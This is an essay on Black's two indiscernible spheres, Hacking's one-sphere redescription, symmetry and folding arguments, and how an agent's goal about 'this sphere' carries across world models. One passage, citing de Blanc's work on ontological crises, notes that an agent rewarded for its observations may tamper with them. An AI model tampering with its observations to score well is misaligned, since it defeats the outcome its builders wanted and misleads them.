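# Black's Two Spheres, the One-Sphere Redescription, and Goals about "This Sphere"

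## The puzzle and the terms it needs

Black's two spheres are a thought experiment in metaphysics about whether two things can be exactly alike and still be two. In the dialogue *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, Black (1952) imagined a universe containing only two exactly similar iron spheres, each one mile across and two miles from the other. In a paper with the same title, Hacking (1975) discussed a similar example from Immanuel Kant, two indistinguishable drops of water, and argued that one can describe such facts equally well with one object instead of two. On a one-sphere description of Black's universe, a traveller who leaves the sphere and goes two miles in a straight line arrives back at the same sphere.

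The dispute turns into a practical problem once somebody in that universe wants something. Put an agent on a sphere and give it a single goal, to keep "this sphere" polished. One account of its surroundings has two spheres in it, the other has one, and no observation so far separates them. What should the agent now want? If there are two spheres, its goal concerns one of them and leaves the other out. If there is one, the goal concerns the only sphere there is. And if the number of spheres is a matter of description, it is unclear what the goal was ever about. (In the two-sphere account an exact twin of the agent has to stand on the other sphere and do whatever the agent does, since a lone agent would itself make the spheres differ.)

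### Qualitative properties and thisness

"The same" has two senses. Philosophers say that neighbours who own cars of the same model and colour drive qualitatively the same car, while a couple who share one car drive numerically the same car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* describes numerical difference as a difference in which objects things are, and qualitative difference as a difference in how they are. Real cars of the same model also differ slightly in how they are, by a scratch or a few atoms, but Black's spheres, by stipulation, do not.

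A qualitative property is one that a speaker can state without naming or pointing to any particular thing. In *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, Adams (1979) says that owning the house at 1011 Rose Avenue, Ann Arbor, is not a qualitative property, even though several people have had it, because it involves that one house. Being a homeowner is qualitative, although it too is a relation to a house, because any house will do. Adams grants that a definition in terms of names and pointing can look circular, though he doubts that it is. He also offers a second definition, which starts from basic properties that involve no particular individual and admits whatever one can build from them with "not", "or" and "there is something such that". He concedes that a critic may still find the notion suspect.

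A thisness is the property of being one particular individual. Yours is the property of being you, which nobody else can have, however closely they resemble you. If we call the spheres Castor and Pollux, as a traveller does in Black's dialogue, then being Castor is a thisness, and so is being Pollux. The older word, haecceity, which Adams traces to the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus, has sometimes suggested an inner soul or essence, but it need not imply either. Caulton and Butterfield (2011) argue in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* that adding the predicate "is Castor" to a language commits one to no more than adding the name "Castor" does.

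Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that every thisness is ultimately qualitative. On his view, being Alexander the Great is just fitting a complete enough description, one that is infinitely long and known only to God. If two things could match in every qualitative property, no such description could single out either of them. Adams therefore takes reality to be purely qualitative if and only if no such pair is possible.

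### The versions of the Identity of Indiscernibles

That thesis is the Identity of Indiscernibles. How much it rules out depends on which properties count:

- **All properties.** No two things share all their properties, thisnesses included.
- **All qualitative properties.** No two things share all their qualitative properties, relational ones included.
- **Intrinsic qualitative properties only.** No two things share all the qualitative properties they have independently of anything outside them.

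The thesis becomes stronger as fewer properties are allowed to count, because things then have fewer ways to differ. Anyone who accepts the intrinsic version must accept the other two, but one can accept the other two without accepting the intrinsic version.

The all-properties version is trivially true. Suppose Castor and Pollux share all their properties. Castor has the property of being identical with Castor, so Pollux has it too, and Pollux is therefore Castor. One of Black's speakers offers a version of this argument, and the other dismisses it as the truism that "different things are different". The complaint is fair, because the only difference the proof gives between two objects is the one it assumes, namely which objects they are.

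Elgin (2025), in *Haeccities and the triviality of the identity of indiscernibles*, questions whether the proof works even as a triviality, by asking what happens when someone tries to name one of two indiscernible objects "a". If the name refers to both, "is identical to a" expresses two properties, and the proof breaks down because it assumes that the phrase expresses one. If the name refers to exactly one, something must have fixed it on that object, and whatever did so also tells the objects apart, so they were never indiscernible. A defender can answer that the thisness exists whether or not anybody can express it, and Elgin agrees that the matter depends on whether one may generalise over properties that one cannot express. The outcome does not affect the qualitative version, but it might affect the agent's goal, since "this sphere" is an attempt at the sort of reference that Elgin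 thinks impossible.

The intrinsic version, by contrast, is probably too strong. Two drops of water or two new cans of Pepsi may well be intrinsic duplicates, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can rule out an extra atom in one of the cans. The intrinsic version also ignores differences that ought to count. If a third sphere were close to Castor and far from Pollux, the two would still match intrinsically, yet a stranger could tell them apart by their surroundings.

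That leaves the qualitative version, which Black's universe challenges and for which Adams reserves the name Identity of Indiscernibles. (The encyclopedia also lists a weaker version that admits properties like being next to the Eiffel Tower. It is of little help with the spheres, because it again allows properties that involve particular objects.) The qualitative version concerns what could exist as well as what does. If it were only about the actual world, an imaginary universe would be no objection to it. Adams sees no reason to believe that the actual world contains two things alike in every qualitative respect.

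### Swap symmetry and statements with one blank

Symmetry establishes that the spheres share *all* their qualitative properties. Checking colour, weight and temperature one by one would not, because the list of such properties is endless.

Rotating the whole universe half a turn about an axis midway between the spheres, at right angles to the line joining them, exchanges Castor and Pollux. Every distance stays the same, and iron lands on iron. This rotation is a swap symmetry, a mapping that carries the universe onto itself, exchanges the spheres and leaves every qualitative fact unchanged. Caulton and Butterfield define a symmetry more generally as a one-to-one rearrangement of all the objects under which every basic property and relation holds of exactly the same things as before.

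Any statement with one blank and no names, such as "__ is two miles from the centre of a sphere one mile across", is true of both spheres or of neither. The notation s(x) stands for the thing the symmetry carries x to.

1. For basic statements this is the definition of a symmetry. "x is iron" is true just when "s(x) is iron" is true, and "x is two miles from y" just when "s(x) is two miles from s(y)" is.
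2. Longer statements come from basic ones by means of "not", "and" and "there is something such that". ("Or" and "every" reduce to these.) If the swap never changes the truth of the parts, it cannot change the truth of a statement made from them with "not" or "and".
3. Suppose there is something y that stands in a certain relation to x. By the steps already taken, s(y) stands in that relation to s(x), so there is something that does. The converse holds because the mapping leaves nothing out: whatever stands in the relation to s(x) is itself s(y) for some y, and that y stands in it to x.
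4. So every name-free statement keeps its truth value when s(x) replaces x throughout. Let the statement have one blank, and let x be either sphere. Then s(x) is the other sphere, and the statement is true of both or of neither.

In the example, Castor satisfies the statement because of Pollux, and Pollux satisfies it because of s(Pollux), which is Castor. The argument holds for any x, so it does not require anyone to have named a sphere. For finite collections of objects, Caulton and Butterfield also prove the converse, that if no one-blank statement is true of one thing and false of another, some symmetry maps one to the other.

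The proof covers only qualitative properties and leaves open whether thisnesses exist. If "is Castor" were added to the basic properties, the half-turn would no longer be a symmetry, because it would carry the sphere that has this property to the one that lacks it. The proof also covers only predicates with one blank. In ordinary space, "__ is two miles from __" is true of the two spheres but false of either sphere and itself, which is why some philosophers call the spheres weakly discernible.

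Any description the agent can give without names or pointing of the sphere it cares about fits both spheres or neither. Even "the sphere with an agent standing on it" fits both, because the agent's twin is standing on the other sphere. If the goal is about one sphere in particular, the agent has to rely on the word "this" to pick it out.

### World models, goals and observations

The agent's two accounts of its surroundings are world models, which describe what exists, what states those things can be in and how the states change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), a paper on artificial agents that replace one model with another, defines such models exactly for small cases. Each model has a finite list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and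 the agent receives an observation with a probability that depends on the new state.

A utility function assigns each state of a world model a number for how well it meets a goal. If each sphere is either polished or dull, the two-sphere model has four states: both polished, only Castor polished, only Pollux polished, and neither polished. The utility function for keeping Castor polished assigns 1 to the first two states and 0 to the others. The one-sphere model has two states, polished and dull. The function assigns no number to either, because it is defined only over the states of the two-sphere model.

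De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis. His own example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal, a steady temperature in some region, is defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to score a state. Defining the goal over observations alone would avoid the problem, since the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builder of an agent wants a change in the world, and an agent rewarded for what it observes may tamper with the observations.

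Agents that learn their models face this difficulty from the start because, as Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions*, the designer has to define the agent's goal before anyone knows what the learned model will contain. Hibbard proposes starting with specifications that will match the right objects once the agent has learned its model. Black's universe is a hard case for that proposal. The specification "iron sphere one mile across" matches one object in the one-sphere model and two in the two-sphere model, and by the one-blank proof, no further qualitative detail will narrow the two to one.

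Two descriptions are empirically equivalent when they predict the same observations for every observer inside the universe. For models of de Blanc's kind, this means that both give the same probability to every possible sequence of observations, whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent looks down at its feet and then straight ahead across the two miles. In the two-sphere state "both polished", it sees a polished surface in each direction. It sees the same in the one-sphere state "polished", because its line of sight returns to the sphere it is standing on. The states "neither polished" and "dull" match in the same way. But in the state "only Castor polished", an agent on Castor sees a polished surface below and a dull sphere ahead, which no state of the one-sphere model can produce. The two models can therefore be empirically equivalent only while the universe stays in a symmetric state,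 where the spheres match in every respect. Once it enters an asymmetric state, where they differ, the one-sphere model is wrong.

### The steps of the task

The agent cannot work out which sphere "this sphere" means before it knows whether there is more than one candidate, and it cannot move its goal to a new model before it knows what the goal was about. That fixes most of the order:

1. Write down the two-sphere description, including what Black's universe leaves out.
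2. Write down the one-sphere description, by treating each pair of points that a swap symmetry exchanges as a single point.
3. Check whether any observer inside the universe could tell the two descriptions apart.
4. Try to count the spheres by the relations between them, without names.
5. Decide whether there is a fact about the number of spheres, or only a choice between two ways of describing the same thing.
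6. Settle what "this sphere" refers to, if it refers to one sphere at all.
7. Carry the utility function from one description to the other, including the states in which the spheres differ.

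## Setting out Black's two-sphere universe

Black wrote his paper as a conversation between two speakers, A and B, so readers have to assemble the two-sphere description from what the speakers assert and take back. A thinks the Identity of Indiscernibles is obviously true, while B thinks it is obviously false and offers the spheres as a counterexample. *The Rumble in the Bundle* repeats the usual account, that A "took a bit of a beating". That is roughly fair, but B also withdraws one answer, abandons one version of the universe and gets a point of geometry wrong, and all three affect what the two-sphere description can contain.

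Kant had used a similar example in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He argued that even if we ignore every internal difference between two drops of water, whether of quality or of quantity, seeing them in different positions at the same time is enough to make them two. Hacking says that Kant thought this a conclusive refutation of Leibniz. As it stands, though, the argument counts only against the intrinsic version of the thesis. Kant sets aside only internal differences, so one drop might still be nearer the window frame than the other. Black's universe contains no third object that could distinguish the spheres in this way.

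### What B stipulates

B asks whether a universe containing only the two iron spheres is logically possible. The spheres are made of chemically pure iron and have the same temperature, colour "and so on". The two-mile distance between them comes up only later, as an example. Later still, B says that the important thing was the symmetry of the arrangement. Two perfect spheres alone in ordinary space are always arranged symmetrically, because a half-turn will exchange them. If the universe contains anything else, symmetry becomes a separate requirement.

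B's universe contains no names, since nobody is there to give any, and B will not let A introduce them from outside. B specifies no laws of nature either. Under Newton's law of gravity, two such spheres released at rest two miles apart would collide within about two hours. They would fall symmetrically, so the counterexample would still work, but a world model has to include how states change, so the agent would have to supply the laws itself. B also assumes, without saying so, that space has its ordinary shape, and A later exploits that omission.

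### Being identical with a, and being somewhere else

Before the spheres appear, A first tries to find a difference by appealing to the property of being identical with a, which B dismisses as trivial. A agrees to do without identity and difference but asks in return to count "relational characteristics", such as being married to Caesar or being at a distance from London. B agrees, saying "Why not?"

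This was generous, because being at a distance from London involves one particular city and so is not a qualitative property. If it counts, being two miles from Castor ought to count as well, and in ordinary space Pollux has that property and Castor does not. B avoids defeat only by insisting that the spheres have no names. O'Connor (1954), in another paper called *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, sets out the general difficulty. A property like being to the left of *this* tree singles things out so well that a supporter of the principle who admits such properties has nearly won already. An opponent who excludes just those properties that only one thing can have begs the question against the principle. The restriction to qualitative properties is fairer than either. It excludes both being at a distance from London and being two miles from Castor because each involves a particular thing, even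 though many objects are at a distance from London.

A tries to distinguish the spheres by distance, since each is at some distance from the other but at no distance from itself. This point matters for counting them. A then argues that their different places must distinguish them.

B replies that this treats places as if they existed independently. On B's view, "different places" can only mean that some distance separates the spheres, and that distance is the same for both. A objects that being in different places is more than being apart, because a sphere can be in its place without any other sphere existing. B answers that it means nothing to say that a sphere is in its place, since where else could it be? A asks the same question about B's own talk of different places, and B partly concedes: "You have a point." B now says that different physical objects must be in different places, so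 to say that the spheres are in different places is only to say that there are two of them. The places differ only because the spheres do, so A cannot use the places to establish that the spheres differ.

O'Connor doubts that two bodies must be in different places. He imagines billiard balls that merge on impact, then separate and continue on their original paths. In such a world, we could never be sure whether a body we saw was one ball, two or many, and we would not adopt the rule that two bodies cannot share a place. He suggests that the rule is a well-supported generalisation that we have come to treat as a definition. If so, B is wrong that "in different places" adds nothing to "two". But the addition doesn't help A, because each sphere is in a different place from the other.

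Whether B may treat places as dependent on objects depends on what space is. Motta (2012), in *Présentation du texte de Max Black L'identité des indiscernables*, the introduction to a French translation of the dialogue, says that the counterexample fails if points of space have an identity independent of physical objects. Hacking concludes the opposite, that if space is absolute in that way, Kant's drops are enough to refute the thesis. They disagree because they count different properties. If being at a particular point counts as a property, each sphere has one that the other lacks, as Motta says. But Hacking is right about the qualitative version of the thesis, which counts only general properties. Absolute space doesn't help A there, because empty space is the same everywhere and the two points are as alike as the spheres.

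### Twenty hands

A's other main argument is that no one could find out that there are two spheres. A says we discover that two things exist only by finding a quality or relation that one has and the other lacks. Without such a difference, nothing could verify even in principle that there are two, and A holds that an unverifiable supposition has no meaning. This view was familiar at the time, and Black's notes quote Bertrand Russell saying much the same in 1940 about two totally indistinguishable things.

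A argues that rejecting the Identity of Indiscernibles has an unwelcome consequence. If the principle is false, B might have twenty hands, with nine extra ones indistinguishable from the left and nine more indistinguishable from the right. Every conceivable test would still fit the supposition that there were only two. And if B had only two hands, nobody could ever know it.

B postpones the answer, describes the spheres first, and comes back to the hands near the end. The reply is that we can verify that there are two things of a kind without finding any property that separates them, because "two" can be a property of the whole arrangement. B gives three examples:

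- Two similar magnetic poles very close together produce a characteristic field, which shows that there are two even if nobody can examine them separately.
- Two exactly similar stars a long way off might reveal themselves through their joint gravitational effect or through interference in their light.
- Physicists, B thinks, say something like this about the electrons inside an atom.

The first example is easy to check. If the force of each pole falls off with the square of the distance, then at ten times each pole's distance from the midpoint, the field is nearly 5 per cent stronger on the line through the poles than at right angles to it. A single pole at the midpoint would produce a field of equal strength in both directions. So we can learn about the number of poles from the field, but anything we learn from it about one pole is also true of the other.

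This refutes A's premise that we can discover two things only by a difference between them. It is less effective at showing that B has only two hands. To match B's left hand in every relation, the nine extra hands would have to be where the left hand is, like O'Connor's merged balls. Ten hands in one place would weigh ten times as much if each kept its own weight, and B could detect them with scales. If the extra hands added no weight and had no other joint effect, B's method could not detect them. B's closing claim that we can verify that there are exactly two therefore assumes that every hand makes some difference to the total. Motta counts this worry, that the number of things could grow without limit, among the strongest arguments on A's side, and cites Michael Della Rocca's 2005 revival of it and Katherine Hawley's 2009 reply.

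A also objects that anyone who approached the two stars would have one on the left and the other on the right, which would distinguish them. B agrees that the stars are distinguishable in the sense that an observer could come to stand in different relations to them. But the observer's arrival would change the universe, and until then neither sphere is on the left or the right of anything. Both spheres have the power to enter into different relations with a third thing, so that power doesn't distinguish them either. The two-sphere description must therefore exclude any lone observer who stands in different relations to the two spheres.

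### Napoleon twice over

The ban still allows observers, without whom the universe would be useless for the agent's purposes. The reason comes out when A objects that talk of miles presupposes a ruler or some other measuring device, so a universe with only two objects could not be spatial at all. Similarly, a chess game needs at least thirty-five things (thirty-two pieces, a board and two players). B is happy to add as many objects as A likes, provided the whole universe stays symmetrical.

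When A says, "You mean any *even* number of objects", B agrees, but B didn't have to. A single unnumbered measuring rod could lie between the spheres, with its midpoint halfway between them. A half-turn exchanges the spheres and carries the rod onto itself, so A can have the third object A asked for.

B then imagines a plane running through all of space, with everything that happens on one side also happening at an equal distance on the other. It would be like a mirror that produced real objects, except that there would be no mirror. Rulers, compasses and weighing machines could all exist. The Battle of Waterloo could take place twice, with Napoleon surrendering in two places at once. Whenever a man married, his twin would be marrying the twin of his fiancée. This addition gives the two-sphere description inhabitants, including the agent and its twin.

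A thinks that sensible inhabitants would never believe in the duplication and would regard the second Napoleon as a reflection. B objects that they could walk through the "mirror" and find sugar just as sweet on the other side. A answers that they would not suppose there was another side, and that a man who walked straight towards the mirror would eventually return to his starting point, in a geometry different from ours. A's reply is the one-sphere description in outline, twenty-three years before Hacking's paper, which never mentions Black.

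B replies that this belief would last only until the day the twins stopped acting alike. A calls this tinkering and says, "You can't have your universe and change it too." B then retracts the reply.

A is right about the universe as B described it. If everything on one side always has an exact duplicate on the other, the twins never diverge, so B cannot appeal to a day when they do. But B's retraction covers only one history. An agent with a goal needs a model of every state its actions might bring about, including "only Castor polished", even if that state never occurs. An agent acting in Black's universe may therefore need the possibility of divergence that B gave up when describing it.

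### Left and right

A has two further objections to the mirror plane. The first is that a man crossing it would have to change shape to keep the two sides symmetrical, perhaps shrinking to nothing and then expanding again. B had not thought of that. The problem is easier to see if we consider the man's twin, who would reach the same point from the other side at the same moment. The man would walk into his twin just as he would walk into a real mirror, and if he stepped aside, his twin would step the same way. So unless bodies can pass through one another, B was wrong that people could cross and taste the sugar.

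The second objection is that a reflected Napoleon would have his heart on the right. B calls this a good point but says it leaves spheres indistinguishable. B then changes the universe again, replacing the plane with a centre of symmetry. Whatever happens at any place also happens at an equal distance on the opposite side of the centre, and no material body can reach the centre. In this universe, B says, identical twins would have to be both right-handed or both left-handed.

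That is false in three dimensions. If the centre is at the origin, duplicating everything through it takes each point (x, y, z) to (−x, −y, −z). Reversing one coordinate is a reflection, which turns a left hand into a right hand. Reversing a second turns it back, and reversing the third turns it into a right hand again.

Suppose Napoleon stands upright facing north, with his heart to the west, on his left. His twin through the centre faces south, with his head pointing down and his heart to the east. A man standing upright and facing south has east on his left, but if he is turned upside down, still facing south, east is on his right. The twin's heart is therefore on his right side, as it was with the mirror.

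B would have been correct on a flat surface, where (x, y) goes to (−x, −y), the two reversals cancel, and the mapping is a half-turn. B may have been picturing the universe as a diagram on paper. Motta's French translation repeats the claim without a note correcting it.

The repair is to use a half-turn about an axis, as the swap symmetry of Black's universe already does. If the spheres lie on the x-axis at equal distances from the origin, each of the mappings below exchanges them:

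| Mapping | Where (x, y, z) goes | Points that stay put | Twin of a man whose heart is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a plane | (−x, y, z) | every point of the plane | heart on the right |
| Inversion through a centre | (−x, −y, −z) | the centre | heart on the right |
| Half-turn about an axis | (−x, −y, z) | every point of the axis | heart on the left |

Under the half-turn, a man who reaches any point on the axis meets his twin there, so people have to avoid a whole line, whereas with B's centre they had to avoid only a point. Avoiding the line is not hard. If an agent sets out from one sphere straight towards the other, its twin sets out at the same time, and they would meet halfway. But if the agent steps to its own left, so does its twin, and they pass because they are facing each other.

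It is less clear that B had to give up the mirror because of Napoleon's heart. A assumes that having one's heart on the left is a quality that a body has in itself. Hacking, discussing gloves, denies this. He holds that a glove alone in the world is neither left-handed nor right-handed, and is handed only with respect to a set of spatial relations. On his view, the two Napoleons match in every distance between parts of the body, and the only other fact is that each is the reverse of the other, which is equally true of both. Someone who thinks handedness is a real quality will side with A and need the half-turn. Since the half-turn works on either view, the two-sphere description should use it.

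### What B has shown

These repairs do not address A's broadest objection. A says that whatever kind of symmetry the universe has, a description in which everything has a twin is not verifiably different from one without the duplication. B answered with the magnetic poles and the stars, but these examples do not quite meet the objection, because each has a single observer who stands apart from the pair and has no twin. In the enlarged universe every instrument is duplicated too, and B does not explain how an inhabitant would detect the duplication.

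At the end, A accuses B of assuming the conclusion. If the description says from the start that the spheres are numerically different though qualitatively alike, it is no surprise that B can "prove" it. B replies that the spheres were meant to illustrate a possibility, not prove it, just as one might illustrate the possibility of nothing being seen by describing a universe in which everybody is blind. B adds that it was for A to find a hidden contradiction in the description, and that A has not found one.

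*Symmetrical Universes and the Identity of Indiscernibles* (1982) defends A's side on different grounds. It argues that attacks like Black's confuse how to specify a difference in quality with whether there is one. B often argues from what nobody could name or pick out, so this objection has some force against the dialogue, but it has little against the universe itself. Swap symmetry guarantees that any name-free statement true of one sphere is true of the other, whether or not anyone is there to make it. A hidden difference in quality would break the symmetry that B stipulated, and any difference that did not break it would be a thisness.

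The accusation of assuming the conclusion is harder to dismiss. A doesn't need to find a contradiction in the two-sphere description if the same universe can also be described as containing one sphere, and A's returning walker suggests that it can. B stipulates that there are two spheres, and nobody has yet shown that B's other stipulations require two. Hacking makes the same objection to Kant: "bland assertion that there are two such objects is not enough."

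## Redescribing the same universe with one sphere

Hacking's paper also has two speakers. K defends Kant's two drops of water, and L, who plays Leibniz, tries to describe the same facts with one drop. Hacking needs L only to do as well as K. He argues that we can describe any imagined universe of objects in space and time so that it obeys the Identity of Indiscernibles, and that we can also describe some of them so that they violate it. If so, no imaginary universe can prove or refute the thesis.

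### K's two drops and L's one

K gets to the two drops by starting with real ones on a window pane and thinking away everything else. Nobody can look at what remains, and however vividly we picture it, we still have to decide how to describe the picture correctly. L therefore proposes a test, which is to list every true statement in K's description that uses only general terms, except "There are two drops", the point at issue. L claims that every statement on the list also belongs in the description of a universe with one drop.

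K finds one that seems not to: "Every drop is ten diameters from a drop." L's reply depends on what space is. Hacking concedes that K is right if space is absolute. But if spatial relations are only relations between objects, then which distances there are depends partly on which objects there are. In that case K cannot use the distance to prove that there are two drops without first establishing the two drops, or absolute space, in some other way. Hacking expects few people to choose absolute space, because it brings unwelcome differences. For example, a universe whose two drops both drift ten yards in the same direction would differ from one in which they stay still, although nothing inside either universe would reveal the difference.

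This reply stops K's deduction but leaves open what is true in L's description. L seems to accept that K's statement is false of the single drop and only refuses to count it as evidence. L could have said instead that the statement is true, because the drop is ten diameters from itself. K's next moves take advantage of L's failure to address this.

K first places a disembodied observer at a point from which two drops are visible. L answers that this universe contains one drop and "a soul that sees double", which Hacking himself calls flippant. K then removes the observer and supposes that each drop reflects the other. "Every drop reflects a drop on its surface" is then true in K's description and, K thinks, false in L's. L replies that the one drop reflects itself. Its surface carries a smaller but exact image of the whole drop, and a law that drops carry such images fits the facts as well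 as K's law does.

K tries to rule this out with physics. If the universe is full of radiation and obeys the laws of optics of a century earlier, the image on one drop can come only from light that left the other. L objects that laws of nature describe what happens or would happen, so K cannot simply declare that those laws hold. K then supposes that our world ran as usual until 1860, when everything vanished except two drops, and says that the laws must be the same before and after. L replies that if the drops have some connection with the earlier world, for example with the eggs that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had for breakfast just before the end, their relations to the eggs will differ and so tell them apart. If they have no such connection, there is no reason to think that the earlier world's laws still hold.

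The dilemma fails if the earlier world was symmetrical too, as in Black's universe with two Napoleons. There would have been two Maxwells eating two breakfasts, and both drops could have exactly the same kind of connection to the past. K could then keep the old optics without telling the drops apart. L would need a single drop that obeys ordinary optics and still shows the image of a drop. This would be possible in a closed space, where light could leave the drop, travel round and return to it, but Hacking never gives L this answer about the drops.

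### Chessboards, paint and the choice of laws

K next borrows an example from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, a universe consisting only of a chessboard whose squares "perceive" one another. Some squares have exactly the same view as others, yet they are different squares. (The pair that Hacking names, QB3 and KB5 in the old notation, must be a slip. A half-turn of the board takes QB3 to KB6, which in modern notation is c3 to f6.)

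L replies that we could equally well describe half a chessboard whose squares perceive as if a mirror stood along the diagonal. Since the half is still symmetrical, L cuts it down again to a quarter, a triangle with one edge of the board as its base and the centre as its tip. A coloured chessboard has exactly four symmetries: leaving it alone, the half-turn, and a flip over each diagonal. The triangle is therefore the smallest piece that contains one representative of everything, and it consists of twelve whole squares and eight halves. Hacking finds no clear way to decide whether the whole board or the quarter has the simpler laws of perception. He leans towards the whole board but thinks the difference is small. He also denies that the whole board is better for being richer, since he agrees with Leibniz that richness comes from variety, not repetition.

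The hardest case for L involves a change in shape. K's two drops move towards each other, touch, form a figure eight and merge into one big drop. L can describe the times before and after this with one drop, but has to account for the figure eight in between. L says that the single drop suddenly divides, in what Hacking calls "meiosis", after a kind of cell division, and that the resulting eight then becomes round. Hacking thinks this sounds odd only because we are used to collisions. If K makes the drops out of green paint and covers them with a film of red, K can use ordinary fluid dynamics to predict where the colours end up. L can match the prediction with a fluid dynamics that looks strange but, according to Hacking, is no less simple.

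Hacking asserts that last claim without writing down either set of laws. He does admit that L would be embarrassed if asked why the single drop divided when it did. K can say that the collision happened when it did because that is when the drops met.

All these replies rely on the general view that a description of an imaginary universe fixes its space and its laws together. Hacking's oldest example is Newton's bucket. Newton imagined a universe containing only a bucket of water that starts to spin, and argued that because the water would climb the sides, spinning differs from rest even when nothing else exists. The physicist Ernst Mach objected that Newton had imposed the laws of our universe on an almost empty one. Hacking's more recent example comes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Suppose three regions freeze solid every three, four and five years respectively, and people in the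 other regions watch each freeze. Every sixty years all three freezes are due at once, so nobody sees anything. The simplest explanation is that the whole universe stopped for a year, but somebody who thinks time cannot pass without change can adopt slightly more complicated laws instead.

L can therefore always give a description with only one object, but it may require peculiar laws. For the drops, the laws must allow an image that no light produces and a division that nothing causes. L's best example needs no peculiar laws, because it changes the shape of time instead.

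### From circular time to closed space

The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined a series of sounds, A B C D A B C D and so on, at equal intervals and with no first or last member. Each A seems to be a different sound with the same qualities and relations as every other A. L suggests that there are only four sounds, each of which occurs once. K objects that one of the four would have to come first, but Ayer's series has no first sound. L replies that this assumes time runs in a line. To give the sounds an order, Hacking supposes that the sounds have memories of those before them. On L's account, time is a circle in which D precedes A, A precedes B, B precedes C, and C precedes the same D that precedes A.

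This is the only place where Hacking explicitly uses a closed loop. His paper never describes a traveller who goes straight ahead through space and comes back to the same drop, though later writers often credit him with that example. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the idea that we could reinterpret the two spheres as one sphere in a non-Euclidean space. The current entry cites the page with the ten diameters for the idea of a sphere at a distance from itself, although L never claims there that the drop is at a distance from itself. Muller (2015), in *The Rise of Relationals*, a paper defending the Identity of Indiscernibles, has a heading for "Hacking's cylindrical space", but Hacking's paper contains no cylinder.

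Adams is more careful, saying that Hacking makes the point "most explicitly about time" and could also make it about space. He then writes the spatial argument for him. On this argument, the most that God could create of Black's universe is "a globe of iron, having internal qualities Q" that one can reach by travelling two diameters "in a straight line from a globe of iron having qualities Q". We could describe this reality as two globes in Euclidean space, or as "a single globe in a non-Euclidean ..." that a straight journey of two diameters from the globe ends at the same globe. The conclusion is that the two descriptions do not describe different possibilities, which Adams goes on to resist. In a footnote, he says that Black had already suggested the point about space, and cites the page with A's returning walker.

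Adams's neutral version uses "a globe" twice and never "another globe", so it leaves open how many globes there are. It also improves on L's treatment of the drops, because the single globe now really is two diameters from itself, along a path someone could travel.

This matters because one-sphere descriptions can be quite different from each other. In *Back to Black* (Calosi and Varzi 2016), a sequel to Black's dialogue, A claims that the universe contains one sphere located in two places. B asks how this differs from a universe with one sphere in one place, and A, who has rejected differences that nobody could verify, ends up admitting that it doesn't. Someone who says instead that the space is closed can answer B, because a traveller who leaves the sphere and keeps going straight can come back to it, which could never happen with a lone sphere in ordinary space.

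### Folding Black's universe at the midpoint

Adams pairs two globes in Euclidean space with one globe in a curved space, but neither he nor Hacking checks whether the two descriptions agree in detail. The work from here on, including the midpoint proof and the table, is this reference's own and uses only standard geometry.

Folding turns the two-sphere description into a one-sphere description by treating every pair of points that a swap symmetry exchanges as one point. If the symmetry moves every point, each point of the folded space has surroundings just like those in the original. If the symmetry leaves a point fixed, the space around that point folds onto itself. Every swap symmetry of Black's Euclidean universe fixes at least one point. Let a and b be the centres of the spheres, d the distance between them, and m their midpoint.

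1. The midpoint is at distance d/2 from a and from b. In Euclidean space no other point is, because any point off the line between them is farther from at least one.
2. A swap symmetry preserves distances and takes a to b and b to a. It therefore takes m to a point that is at distance d/2 from b and from a.
3. Only m is such a point, so the symmetry leaves m where it is.

Folding the universe therefore always produces a place unlike the rest of space, and its character depends on the mapping we use. With the reflection, the plane becomes a boundary where space ends. With the half-turn, space around the axis becomes like the surface of a cone, and a circle of radius r around the axis has a circumference of πr instead of the usual 2πr. With the inversion, a spherical surface of radius r around the centre has an area of 2πr² instead of the usual 4πr².

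In the two-sphere description, the journey from Castor to Pollux is two miles long, measured between centres. In each case, folding makes the second mile coincide with the first in reverse. A traveller who sets off along the line from one sphere to the other therefore reaches the midpoint after one mile and goes back along the same path, arriving at the side of the sphere from which the journey began. The traveller turns back rather than going round a loop, so the journey differs from the one on Adams's globe.

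Black's character B unintentionally suggests a way to remove the special point, which is to make the centre of symmetry unreachable. This works if "unreachable" means that the centre is not part of space, because the inversion then moves every remaining point. If the centre exists but something keeps bodies away from it, the special point is still there after folding.

Even the first reading has a drawback. Because inversion reverses left and right, a Napoleon who travels far enough round the missing centre of the folded universe comes home with his heart on the other side. Folding with the half-turn would avoid this, but we would have to remove the whole axis. Folding with the reflection would be worse, since removing its plane would cut space in two and leave no path between the spheres.

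Folding with the half-turn does help L with the collision. K's two drops approach the axis from opposite sides. In the folded universe there is one drop, which drifts towards the axis, touches it and closes up around it. The drop changes shape then because it has reached the axis, so L no longer needs an uncaused division. But L now has an axis that exists before any drop gets there, which is awkward because L's first reply to K was that spatial relations depend on objects.

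Folding also answers an objection in the older entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the objection, three identical spheres lie in a row, with the outer two equally far from the middle one. Anyone who identifies indiscernible things must first identify the outer two. That seems to leave two identical spheres, which must then be identified as well, even though the middle sphere's position distinguished it from the others. The second step does not follow if we identify the outer two by folding. The swap that exchanges the outer spheres leaves the middle sphere's centre in place, so the middle sphere folds onto itself and keeps only half its volume, while the outer two merge into one full-sized sphere. The two that remain are not exact duplicates, so there is no reason to identify them.

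### Pairs of descriptions that match

The example that Muller discusses closes space without folding Black's universe. One direction of ordinary space closes up, so that anyone who goes two miles that way returns to the starting point, while the other two directions stay infinite. This space, which we can call a ring two miles round, is a three-dimensional relative of the surface of a cylinder. Despite Adams's phrase "tightly curved", it is flat in the geometer's sense. Any small region of it obeys Euclid's geometry exactly, just as a sheet of paper can be rolled into a tube without stretching. The ring contains one iron sphere.

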